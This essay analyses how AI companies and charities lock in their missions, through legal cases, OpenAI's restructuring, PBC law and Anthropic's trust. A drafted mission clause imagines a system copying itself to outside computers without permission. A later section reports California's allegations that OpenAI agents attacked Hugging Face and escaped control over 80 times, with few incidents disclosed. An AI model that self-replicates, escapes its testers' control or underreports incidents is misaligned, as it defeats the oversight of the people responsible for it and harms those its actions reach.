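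A constitution can also survive by changing. Norway's constitution has had 316 amendments in 67 years of its history, and these turned a constitutional monarchy into effectively a parliamentary system. Many of the amendments were clear improvements, such as extending the vote and letting Jews enter the country. But a charity that changed as much would be a clear example of mission substitution. Countries usually want a constitution that will keep working, whereas the founders of a charity or an AI company may want a particular purpose to last.

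The part of this research that applies best to companies is its explanation of why written limits work. No outside authority enforces a constitution against a government with an army, so citizens have to act together, and each is afraid to confront the government alone. A clear text gives them a shared definition of a violation, so each can expect others to recognize one too. Companies are subject to courts, but their staff face a similar problem. An engineer who thinks her employer has betrayed a vague mission cannot tell whether her colleagues agree. If the mission requires the company to stop selling a product that fails a test, and it keeps selling one that failed, she can be fairly sure they agree.

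### Redrafting OpenAI's mission in four steps

OpenAI's mission, to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", names the broadest possible beneficiary and has none of the other features. Suppose that a drafter tries to improve it one sentence at a time, using illustrative numbers. The drafter begins with a definition:

> Artificial general intelligence means any AI system that can do at least 80 percent of the paid work people do at computers, and do it as well as the average person who does that work.

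The company can no longer say that a system is not AGI because it has not earned enough money. But it can still say that a weak, free chatbot benefits all of humanity, even if it sells AGI itself only to a few large corporations. The drafter therefore adds a measurable floor:

> Within three years of first selling such a system, the company will offer the same system in every country where this is legal, at a monthly price no higher than one day's median income there.

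The words "the same system" rule out the weak chatbot. A company could still argue that a dangerous system benefits people as long as they can afford it. The floor measures only access, so it even gives the company an excuse to release a doubtful system on time. A trigger deals with one such danger:

> If a safety test shows that a system can copy itself to outside computers without permission, the company will stop selling it, and will not train a more capable system until a repaired version passes the same test.

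This excludes the argument that the company should carry on because a delay would deprive people of the benefits. But the company still runs the test. If a system copies itself, the company can decide that the testers had, in effect, given it permission. The last addition is an outside interpreter:

> Three named universities will appoint a panel of five people who own no shares in AI companies. The panel will choose the tests, decide whether a system has met any condition in this mission, and publish its reasons. The company will give the panel the access it needs and follow its decisions.

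The company can no longer excuse its own system. However, the mission binds only "the company", so a licensed partner could keep selling the system after the panel told the company to stop. Another sentence could cover partners, but a good lawyer would then look for other gaps.

The mission has grown from nine words to well over a hundred, and a board with the power to amend it could still delete them all. But disputes about it are now much narrower. An expert with access can usually determine whether a system copied itself during a test, while reasonable people can disagree for years about whether a product benefits humanity. The redraft has also lost some scope, because the original mission covers AGI built by anyone and the additions mostly cover what one company trains and sells.

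### The costs of precision

The price limit in the redraft could itself replace the goal. To sell its best system cheaply everywhere, the company might make that system less useful, or fund distribution with money that would have done more good in medical research. Studies of goal setting have repeatedly found that specific, challenging targets improve performance. But people who pursue them may neglect whatever the targets leave out, and some cheat.

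Pursuing measurable results can displace a charity's mission, much as pursuing revenue can. A contributor to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *We're Lost But Making Good Time* regretted having avoided talk of "community building" because it was hard to measure and hard to sell to stakeholders. A 2003 Stanford Social Innovation Review article describes funders retreating from more ambitious, longer-term aims, and quotes a foundation officer who said the board wanted "tangible results next year". *When the means modify the ends* (2020) examines how pressure to demonstrate impact can lead nonprofits to change what they consider their fundamental purpose.

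The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Don't Sacrifice Substance for Results* warns that when a foundation insists on intermediate outcomes at the start of a project, it commits itself to means before anyone knows whether they lead to the desired end. This is a good reason to measure final outcomes where possible, but doing so is harder in AI safety, where the final outcome might be a catastrophe that the tests are supposed to prevent. The drafter can reduce the risk of committing to the wrong means by using numbers only to define failure, so that a company fails if it misses a minimum but can't claim success just by reaching it.

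Narrow purposes can also become obsolete. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railroads and the telegraph. The March of Dimes had just outgrown a narrow purpose when it adopted a broad mission in 1958, but donors found the new mission too broad to understand.

Precise wording about AI is likely to become outdated faster than precise wording about most subjects. OpenAI's founders wrote its certificate seven years before ChatGPT, so they could hardly have chosen the right tests for it. The definition in the redraft has the same weakness. It compares AI with the average person who does a job, and if AI takes over most computer work, there may be few such people left. The 2007 working paper argues more generally that a rigid text can work well when its surroundings change slowly and badly when they change fast.

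Some parts of a mission can be harder to amend than others. Myanmar's 2008 constitution requires three-quarters of the legislature to approve any amendment, and certain clauses also require a referendum. An AI company could make its beneficiaries, its ranking of aims and its choice of interpreter very hard to change, and allow quicker changes to tests and numbers. But the tests and numbers largely determine what the mission requires in practice. If management could change them on its own, it could lower a standard just before a product had to meet it, so even the quicker changes should need the outside interpreter's consent.

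### Fixed rules and stated reasons

Founders who distrust fixed rules can write principles and explain the reasons for them. A company could promise a fixed rule, such as "no investor will receive more than 100 times their investment", or a principle with its reason, such as "most of the wealth from AGI should go to the public, because the public bears much of the risk".

A fixed rule is easier to get around when its drafters overlooked something. The company could keep to the limit on investors' returns and pay the excess to its executives, whom the rule does not mention. This would clearly violate the principle. Rules also produce bad results in unforeseen cases, as when the naturalization bureau refused to count Bernt Balchen's time in Antarctica toward the required five years' residence. If the law had explained the purpose of that requirement, officials might have found it easier to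 help him.

A principle is easier to reinterpret when the people applying it would gain from a particular answer and the facts are complicated. An executive who has to decide how much wealth is "most", and over what period, can reach a profitable conclusion without being dishonest. If the rule were a cap of 100 times, the same executive would have to announce a change or break the rule to go beyond it.

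Attaching a reason to a fixed rule closes some loopholes, but it also gives people a way to argue that the rule no longer applies. OpenAI argued this way when it gave up its profit cap, and Anthropic did when it gave up its commitment to pause. Either company may have been right about the facts, but companies tend to conclude that a reason no longer holds at about the time the rule starts to hurt their business.

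One solution is for the text to say that a rule also covers cases its drafters missed if the stated reason applies to them, and that only a formal amendment can release the company from the rule when the reason no longer holds. The executives' bonuses would then break the limit on returns, and a change in the market would not remove the limit. The company would have to keep following a pointless rule until it completed an amendment, but that seems tolerable if the process takes months rather than years, because the company has to make its case in public.

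Fixed rules are most useful for the few decisions that founders can describe in advance and that will come under the most pressure, such as whether to release a model that has failed a test. Principles suit decisions that are too varied to list, but they need an interpreter who does not gain from the answer. Norway's constitution uses both. Its two-thirds requirement for amendments is a fixed rule that anyone can check by counting votes. It also forbids amendments that would alter the constitution's "spirit", a principle that requires judgment and that did not prevent the change from royal to parliamentary government.

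## What the law requires before a purpose can change

Careful wording protects a mission only if somebody can enforce it. American law protects a charity's purpose much more strongly than a company's. A charity holds its assets for a particular purpose and usually needs a court's permission to spend them on a different one. A company's shareholders can generally agree to change its purpose, even if the company has promised to benefit the public. OpenAI must follow both sets of rules because a nonprofit controls its business.

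### How charity law ties money to a purpose

A purpose clause is the sentence in an organization's founding legal document that states what it exists to do. A charity's purpose clause also restricts how it can use its assets. *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, which a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent to California's attorney general in April 2025, states that California requires a nonprofit organized for charitable purposes to devote all its assets to those purposes, as if it held them in trust. OpenAI's articles of incorporation contain a similar promise. Johnson, a reporter for CalMatters, found that a deputy attorney general had reminded the company of this promise in December 2024, writing that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose".

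Directors can usually amend the purpose clause. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the board of a nonprofit without voting members can generally do so by a vote, and OpenAI changed its clause in 2020. But in California, at least, property that a charity already owns must still be used for the old purpose. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a charity had leased out its hospital and planned to spend much of the rent on clinics for poor people. A state appeal court ruled that the charity could not stop running a hospital in order to run clinics, although both purposes were charitable.

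State attorneys general hold most of the power to enforce these rules. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Only Delaware's voters elect her. Other people can seldom sue. California's attorney general can let a private person, called a relator, sue on the state's behalf, but in 2025 refused to let Elon Musk do so against OpenAI.

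There is good reason to restrict who can sue, because OpenAI would face constant lawsuits if anyone who might benefit from AGI could take it to court. But the restriction makes the security of a charity's purpose depend on one public office's willingness to defend it, and that office has many other charities to supervise.

### When a charity has too much money

A charity that can no longer carry out its purpose can ask a court to apply cy pres, a doctrine that lets a judge redirect the assets to a purpose close to the original. *Beyond Donor Intent* lists three things the charity must traditionally prove: the original purpose has become impossible or impracticable, that purpose was charitable, and the donor had a general charitable intent, meaning they would have preferred a revised purpose to none. Without that intent, the gift fails and the money usually returns to the donor's estate.

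An achieved or unattainable goal meets this test fairly easily. If a goal has merely become expensive, or a poor use of money, the result depends on what "impracticable" means. The California appeal court in *Estate of Puckett* relied on an earlier decision that required the difficulty to be permanent. Beyond that there is little agreement. Tait (2018) quotes judges in Iowa and Washington, D.C., who looked for a precise definition and found none.

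The best-known attempt to stretch it involved a charity with more money than its founder had expected. Beryl Buck, a widow from wealthy Marin County, north of San Francisco, died in 1975. *The San Francisco Foundation* (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, 1998) reports that she left $7.6 million, mostly in oil company shares, to care for the county's needy and for other charitable purposes there. The shares soared, and Quimbee's *In re Estate of Buck* puts the trust at about $340 million ten years later, when federal law required it to give away at least 5 percent, or about $17 million, each year.

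The San Francisco Foundation, which administered the trust, asked a court to let it spend some of the money outside Marin County. In the foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, a member of the committee that distributed the grants recalled that they could keep spending in Marin "until every last rut in the county's roads is filled". The foundation reasoned that Buck was a prudent woman who might have set other conditions if she had known how much money there would be.

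In 1986 the court refused to let the money be spent outside Marin. LawShelf's *Modification of Charitable Trusts* explains that Marin still had charitable needs, so the purpose was still viable. The money might well have done more good in poorer counties nearby, but that did not make spending it in Marin impracticable.

Dale (1987) argues in *The Buck Trust* that cy pres had always been narrower than the foundation claimed, and that the foundation's lawyers knew this. They hoped to change the law by appealing to higher courts, but nobody appealed. Because the case ended in a trial court, the decision does not bind other judges, although law courses still teach it.

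The foundation was probably right about where the money was needed, and the ruling was a loss to people in those counties. But an organization can nearly always find something more useful to do than what its founder asked for, especially if it can choose how to measure usefulness. If that were enough to justify changing a purpose, trustees could replace it whenever they preferred another.

### When a charity has too little

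The Barnes Foundation, by contrast, was running out of money by 2002. Albert Barnes had assembled a collection of paintings by Matisse, Renoir and others in a gallery in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, and required it to stay there. The foundation asked a court for permission to move the collection downtown and to expand the board from five seats to 15.

The court used the doctrine of deviation, which allows a judge to change how a trust operates but not its purpose. Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered?* quotes a Pennsylvania court, which described the judge's task as working out what the founder would have done in conditions he did not anticipate. *The real meaning of a court battle*, an opinion article in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, stresses that Judge Stanley Ott was deciding whether the foundation could afford to pursue its mission in Merion, not whether to alter that mission.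 The foundation's charter gave the mission as promoting education and the appreciation of the fine arts.

According to Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood*, Ott first told the board to estimate how much it could raise by selling the art it did not display, and to study whether the move made economic sense. He would allow the move only if it was the least drastic departure from Barnes's wishes. He approved it in December 2004 because he concluded that the gallery probably could not survive just by selling assets.

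But the financial necessity depended partly on the funders who offered to relieve it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004) reported that three Philadelphia foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved. Quimbee's *The Barnes Foundation, a Corporation* confirms that the board's petition relied on this condition. The same money would presumably have kept the gallery open in Merion for many years. The funders wanted a different arrangement, and their preference became the reason it was necessary. This is a case of resource dependence that a judge approved. In Ott's defense, he could not order anyone to donate to a gallery in Merion, and a bankrupt gallery would have served neither Barnes's wishes nor the public.

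A group of the gallery's friends, some of its students and Montgomery County later tried to reopen the case, and the county proposed ways to keep the gallery solvent where it was. Judge Ott ruled that the challengers had no standing, meaning no legal right to bring the matter to court. Broad Street Review, whose commentary is openly hostile to the move, argues that the county's proposals would have cost taxpayers nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *Barnes Foundation's disputed relocation is upheld by judge* (2011) reports that the new museum was already under construction when Ott again declined to revisit his decision.

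The two cases differ mainly in what the judge treated as the purpose. The Marin court treated the county as part of Buck's purpose, whereas Ott treated Merion as part of the means. The move replaced Barnes's purpose if he meant to show his paintings in the way he had chosen, but may have saved it if he meant to teach art. The law can answer Perrow's problem of telling ends from means, but only because it lets one person, the judge, decide.

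A broad purpose gives directors more freedom because it almost never becomes impossible to carry out. A board that must spend its money in Marin needs a judge's approval to spend any of it in Oakland, while a board that must benefit humanity can change nearly everything it does without asking anyone. OpenAI could not easily have used cy pres to escape its mission on grounds of cost, since a charity too poor to build AGI can still fund research or advise governments. But it did not need to, because it could argue that its new structure served the same mission.

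### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

OpenAI asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to a restructuring, rather than asking a court to release it from its purpose. Under its first plan, the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the finances. In May 2025, after talks with Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

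The campaigners behind the April petition wanted the nonprofit's assets to go to an independent charity. LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* describes their precedent, Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and eventually gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) replied that the health cases relied on a statute about health facilities, and that its nonprofit was not converting into anything.

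OpenAI also argued that it had never diverted charitable assets. It said that in 2019 its nonprofit had transferred assets to the new for-profit arm in return for a stake that an independent valuer judged to be worth the same. The charity still owned that stake, which was now its main asset. If this is right, charity law's property rules can ensure that a charity gets a fair price for its technology, but they cannot easily control what the buyer does with it afterwards.

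In its letter, OpenAI again cited its need for capital as the reason to restructure, and added that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its existing structure. The Barnes board had made much the same argument, but it had to show a judge in open court that nothing less drastic would work, while OpenAI negotiated in private.

The result was a public benefit corporation (PBC) under the nonprofit, which became the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the terms, and Delaware's statement adds a few. The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It holds this power through a special class of shares, Class N, which only the foundation can decide to give up.

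The foundation's power over the board comes from its Class N shares, not from its stake of about 26 percent, then worth $130 billion. It would have the same power with a 10 percent stake, as long as it held those shares. Microsoft's slightly larger stake, about 27 percent, did not give it the right to appoint directors.

Company directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. On other issues they may weigh profit against the mission, so it matters which issues count as safety issues. Choosing when to release a powerful model is both a safety decision and a commercial one. The terms do not specify who decides whether an issue concerns safety, so the directors will normally decide that themselves.

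A safety and security committee of the foundation's board oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt even a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. A contract effectively gives it the right to approve the company's actions in this area. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, but that much would depend on its members.

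The memorandum also determines which changes need the foundation's consent and which ones California must hear about first.

| Change | Does the foundation decide? | Notice to California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| The company's stated mission | Yes, by consenting | At least 21 days |
| Sale of control of the company | Yes, by consenting | At least 21 days |
| The foundation's sole right to appoint directors | Yes, by consenting | At least 21 days |
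| The company's governance guidelines | Yes, by consenting | Not listed |
| The safety committee's authority | Yes | In advance, if the change is material |
| The foundation's own purpose clause | Yes | Not listed |

Despite the seemingly serious gap in the last row, the foundation could hardly change its purpose in secret in practice. It promised only that its purpose would be the same "as of" the restructuring, but the company's mission has to match the foundation's. The foundation would therefore have to change the company's mission too, which would require notice. Delaware is also entitled to hear in advance about significant changes in governance.

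A right to notice is also weaker than a veto. It gives Attorney General Bonta three weeks to study a proposal, and the foundation must pay the reasonable costs of any experts he uses. To stop the change, he would then have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

Other terms mostly require the company to provide information. Its senior people must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Delaware also required it to use the principles in OpenAI's Charter. This gives the Charter's promise to assist a rival slightly more legal weight than it had when the Charter was only a web page.

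### Why Musk's case failed

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose without an attorney general. He had co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million, and he argued that these donations created a charitable trust. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's restructuring immediately. But Fortune (2025) reported that she strongly indicated she would be inclined to stop it if such a trust existed.

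The trial lasted three weeks in the spring of 2026. Musk wanted $150 billion paid into a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and started selling the Picassos. The nine jurors heard about Altman's dismissal and return, and about a journal in which Greg Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out.

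The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and it did not go beyond that first question on its form. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that he had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims against OpenAI and Microsoft on May 18.

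No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, called the result a substantive decision and said the facts were that OpenAI is a mission-driven nonprofit, but the jury was never asked to decide that. The ruling was also more than the technicality Musk called it, since time limits exist partly to stop people from saving a claim until it is most damaging to a competitor.

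Musk said he would appeal the dismissal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* reported his reasons). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the judge as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Appeal courts rarely overturn a jury on a question of fact, so his chances look poor.

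The time limit is a particular problem when a mission changes gradually. A donor who sued in 2019 would have faced a company with capped profits and a nonprofit firmly in charge, and a judge might reasonably have asked what the harm was. By the time the harm was clear, the first steps were too old to challenge in court. California's attorney general has more time, up to ten years for claims about charitable trusts.

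### The agreement after a year

*OpenAI Report Card* is advocacy by opponents of the restructuring, so its grades are not an independent audit. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The memorandum gave the foundation a year to have at least one director, besides Kolter, who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. Two of its 11 directors were then not on the company's board.

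The critics also object to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its leaders have a stake. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares. The memorandum requires "robust" policies on conflicts of interest but does not forbid such contracts, so the contract alone does not show a breach.

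The critics write that the memorandum requires the foundation to staff and fund its safety committee properly, but it contains no such clause. The closest clause requires the company to provide whatever staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The attorneys general should probably have asked for a clause on the committee's staffing and funding, but the critics have not shown that OpenAI broke a promise.

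In May 2026, during the Musk trial, a coalition of more than 50 groups asked Bonta to revisit the deal. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) argued that evidence from the trial showed OpenAI was abandoning its charitable mission for profit.

The regulators had described the agreement very differently. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta said his office had won concessions ensuring that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety. Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". OpenAI says it has stayed committed to its mission throughout, and that since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

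Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of the agreement. OpenAI has evidently carried out the parts that outsiders can check, such as keeping the foundation in control and appointing another independent director on time. The critics expected those arrangements to change how the company behaved, and the attack on Hugging Face gave them reason to doubt that the arrangements had done so.

### California's lawsuit

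Bonta opened an investigation into the attack in September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing POLITICO, noted that Bonta had signed the agreement requiring an internal committee to review the safety of OpenAI's models. On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had them under strict control. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times,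 but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Attorney General Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

No court has ruled on these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that OpenAI took the problem seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information. If he is right, the memorandum's regular meetings had not given his office the information it needed.

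Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. He could have used either law against a company without a mission. He chose them even though he supervises OpenAI's nonprofit under charity law and had a signed agreement with it about safety.

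The choice makes practical sense. To win a case about the mission, Bonta would have to persuade a judge that careless testing conflicts with ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI could reply that it makes dangerous models safe by testing them, and the judge would have little basis for deciding who was right. In a case about misleading statements, the judge can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did.

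The remedies are also more useful. Bonta is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe at most $200,000 if the court counted only the 80 incidents, a small sum for OpenAI, but up to $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. Any penalty against the foundation would come out of charitable assets, which the attorney general is supposed to protect.

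Bonta has unusually strong powers over OpenAI's mission, but when he had an urgent complaint about safety, he relied on laws that require no agreement about what the mission means. Those laws also apply to OpenAI's rivals, which answers part of Pusateri's objection. The mission may still be enforceable, because Bonta reserved his rights when he signed the memorandum, and a breach of other laws can support a claim of unlawful business practices.

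Consumer law also gives companies a reason to boast in general terms and promise nothing that anyone could test, because it is easier to sue over a precise statement than a vague one. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) describes a similar pattern in lawsuits by shareholders. A court allowed a claim against General Motors over a statement that its driverless cars kept the "human out of the loop", because remote operators had intervened every four or five miles. But when Tesla described its technology as "absurdly safe", courts treated the phrase as mere sales talk.

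### How weakly a public benefit corporation binds itself

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's for-profit business. Under Delaware law, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The law does not specify how much weight each should get, so a board could say it had balanced them whether it delayed a model for a year to make it safer or released it on time.

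A director generally satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, free of personal conflicts of interest, and one that some sensible person might approve. This standard protects directors who sacrifice profit against shareholders' claims that they neglected their job, but it does very little to make reluctant directors sacrifice anything.

Members of the public cannot sue a Delaware PBC for failing to balance these interests, even if its public benefit is the welfare of all humanity. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can. At OpenAI's June 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of shares. For a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. Anthropic's listing has therefore made it much easier for concerned shareholders to sue its directors, although they would still have to show that the directors failed to meet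 the lenient standard. Most people who own $2 million of shares also have a financial reason to prefer profit.

Delaware once required a supermajority of shareholders to approve giving up public benefit corporation (PBC) status. Since 2020, a simple majority of the voting shares has been enough, unless the company's certificate sets a higher bar. No court has to find that the public benefit has become impossible, and the company keeps all its assets. OpenAI's business is better protected than most because it cannot amend its stated mission without approval from its parent charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and notice to California Attorney General Rob Bonta. A PBC without such a parent would not have this protection.

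A company can give up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) with little effort, as Elon Musk's xAI did. It was a Nevada PBC for about a year, from 2023 to 2024, and then became an ordinary corporation. In 2024 Musk also sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyers could have pointed to xAI's change, but in May 2025 they were still describing xAI as a PBC.

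## Boards and trustees who can overrule investors

The directors of a public benefit corporation may put its mission ahead of profit, but shareholders normally elect them and can replace any who do so too often. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore given power to mission guardians, people whom investors do not choose and who may put the mission above investors' returns. These guardians are the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

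How much power guardians have depends on who appoints them, what they can block, who can remove them and who will fund the company over the next year. Funding matters because guardians can forbid a company to sell a product, but they cannot make anyone invest in it, supply it or work for it. A company with several years' cash can survive an unpopular veto, but one that has to raise money next month may not.

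Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, know of only three companies in which guardians can override investors and the mission was always likely to conflict sharply with profit. The oldest is Ben & Jerry's.

### Ben & Jerry's and its Israeli license

In 2000, Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont company known for its progressive politics, agreed to a takeover by Unilever, a consumer goods multinational. Under the deal, Ben & Jerry's kept its own board, controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the "social mission" and "brand integrity", while Unilever controlled operations and finances. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

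In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the firm that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. It said sales in the occupied Palestinian territories were inconsistent with its values. Opponents of the decision boycotted Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the dispute between Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever went to court.

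In 2022, before the license ran out, Unilever bypassed the directors by giving the Israeli firm everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. In 2025, Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. That December, Magnum imposed term limits on the directors, who had supposedly answered only to themselves. The limits forced out their chair, Anuradha Mittal, over her objections.

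Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble", because the guardians harmed investors and also achieved the opposite of their mission as they understood it. The harm to investors is hard to measure. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the ice cream dispute and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, but the dispute probably explains only part of that loss. In December 2021 Unilever had also bid £50 billion for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. GlaxoSmithKline rejected the bid, and many of Unilever's own shareholders disliked it.

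The directors failed completely if they wanted nobody to sell Ben & Jerry's in the settlements, but they got some of what they wanted if the aim was for their own company to stop taking part, since Ben & Jerry's said after the deal that it would no longer profit from sales in Israel. Without these directors, Unilever would presumably have kept renewing the license and the ice cream would have stayed on sale anyway, so their main loss was the chance to end the sales later.

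### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors, including Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. On the 17th, the other four dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision just before the public did.

The directors appointed one interim chief executive on Friday and another on Sunday. By Monday, nearly all the employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. They included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. On Tuesday night, Altman agreed to return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat on the board.

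OpenAI's directors had very strong legal powers by the usual measures. They chose their own successors, investors could not remove them, and they could dismiss Altman, the chief executive, without anyone else's approval. But they could not run OpenAI without the people who wanted him back. Microsoft supplied the computers, and the staff were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company staying intact.

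Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly to protect OpenAI's safety mission. However, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. The two are hard to separate, because a board can't supervise safety if it can't believe its chief executive. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Still, if the review is right, the episode looks more like a dispute over honesty that the directors handled badly, and is weaker evidence about guardians who care too much about a mission.

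Fried and Reiter count OpenAI as a second case of double trouble. The dismissal nearly wiped out the investors, and the researchers Fried and Reiter describe as the most safety-minded, including Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually left to start competing companies. But the investors' danger passed quickly, and the employees' share sale went ahead three months later. The departures may also have had other causes, since the Superalignment team that Sutskever helped lead was short of computing power. Safety researchers who join or found a rival still do useful work, although OpenAI may be less careful without them.

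### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed its trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds Class T stock, which has no claim on profits but lets the trust elect four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that one of those four seats has an additional approval requirement.

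The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. They must notify the board's nominating committee first, but they don't need its approval. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely. The founders helped select the first trustees, and the law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Because the trust controls most board seats, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

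The trust exercises its power mostly through the directors it elects. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic's filing excludes daily management and strategy from the trustees' authority. The trust's direct powers seem narrow, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as able to stop company decisions. Under the scaling policy described earlier, the trustees must approve any decision to go ahead with a high-risk model on the grounds that rivals are worse. Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance if it plans to transfer a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that the board decides whether to release a dangerous model.

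The trust's power to choose a majority of directors is still strong, if the trust uses it. All four of its seats were filled by mid-April 2026, but one of the directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The trust's directors then held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. The trust therefore went nearly five months without the majority it could have had, during preparations for the largest share sale in history.

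The trust itself also had a vacancy. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), but one of the five places was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment the trust announced in January, is a former justice of California's supreme court (Anthropic 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical expertise can ask hard questions, but they have to rely on other people to judge whether the answers are true.

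### Who can switch the trust off

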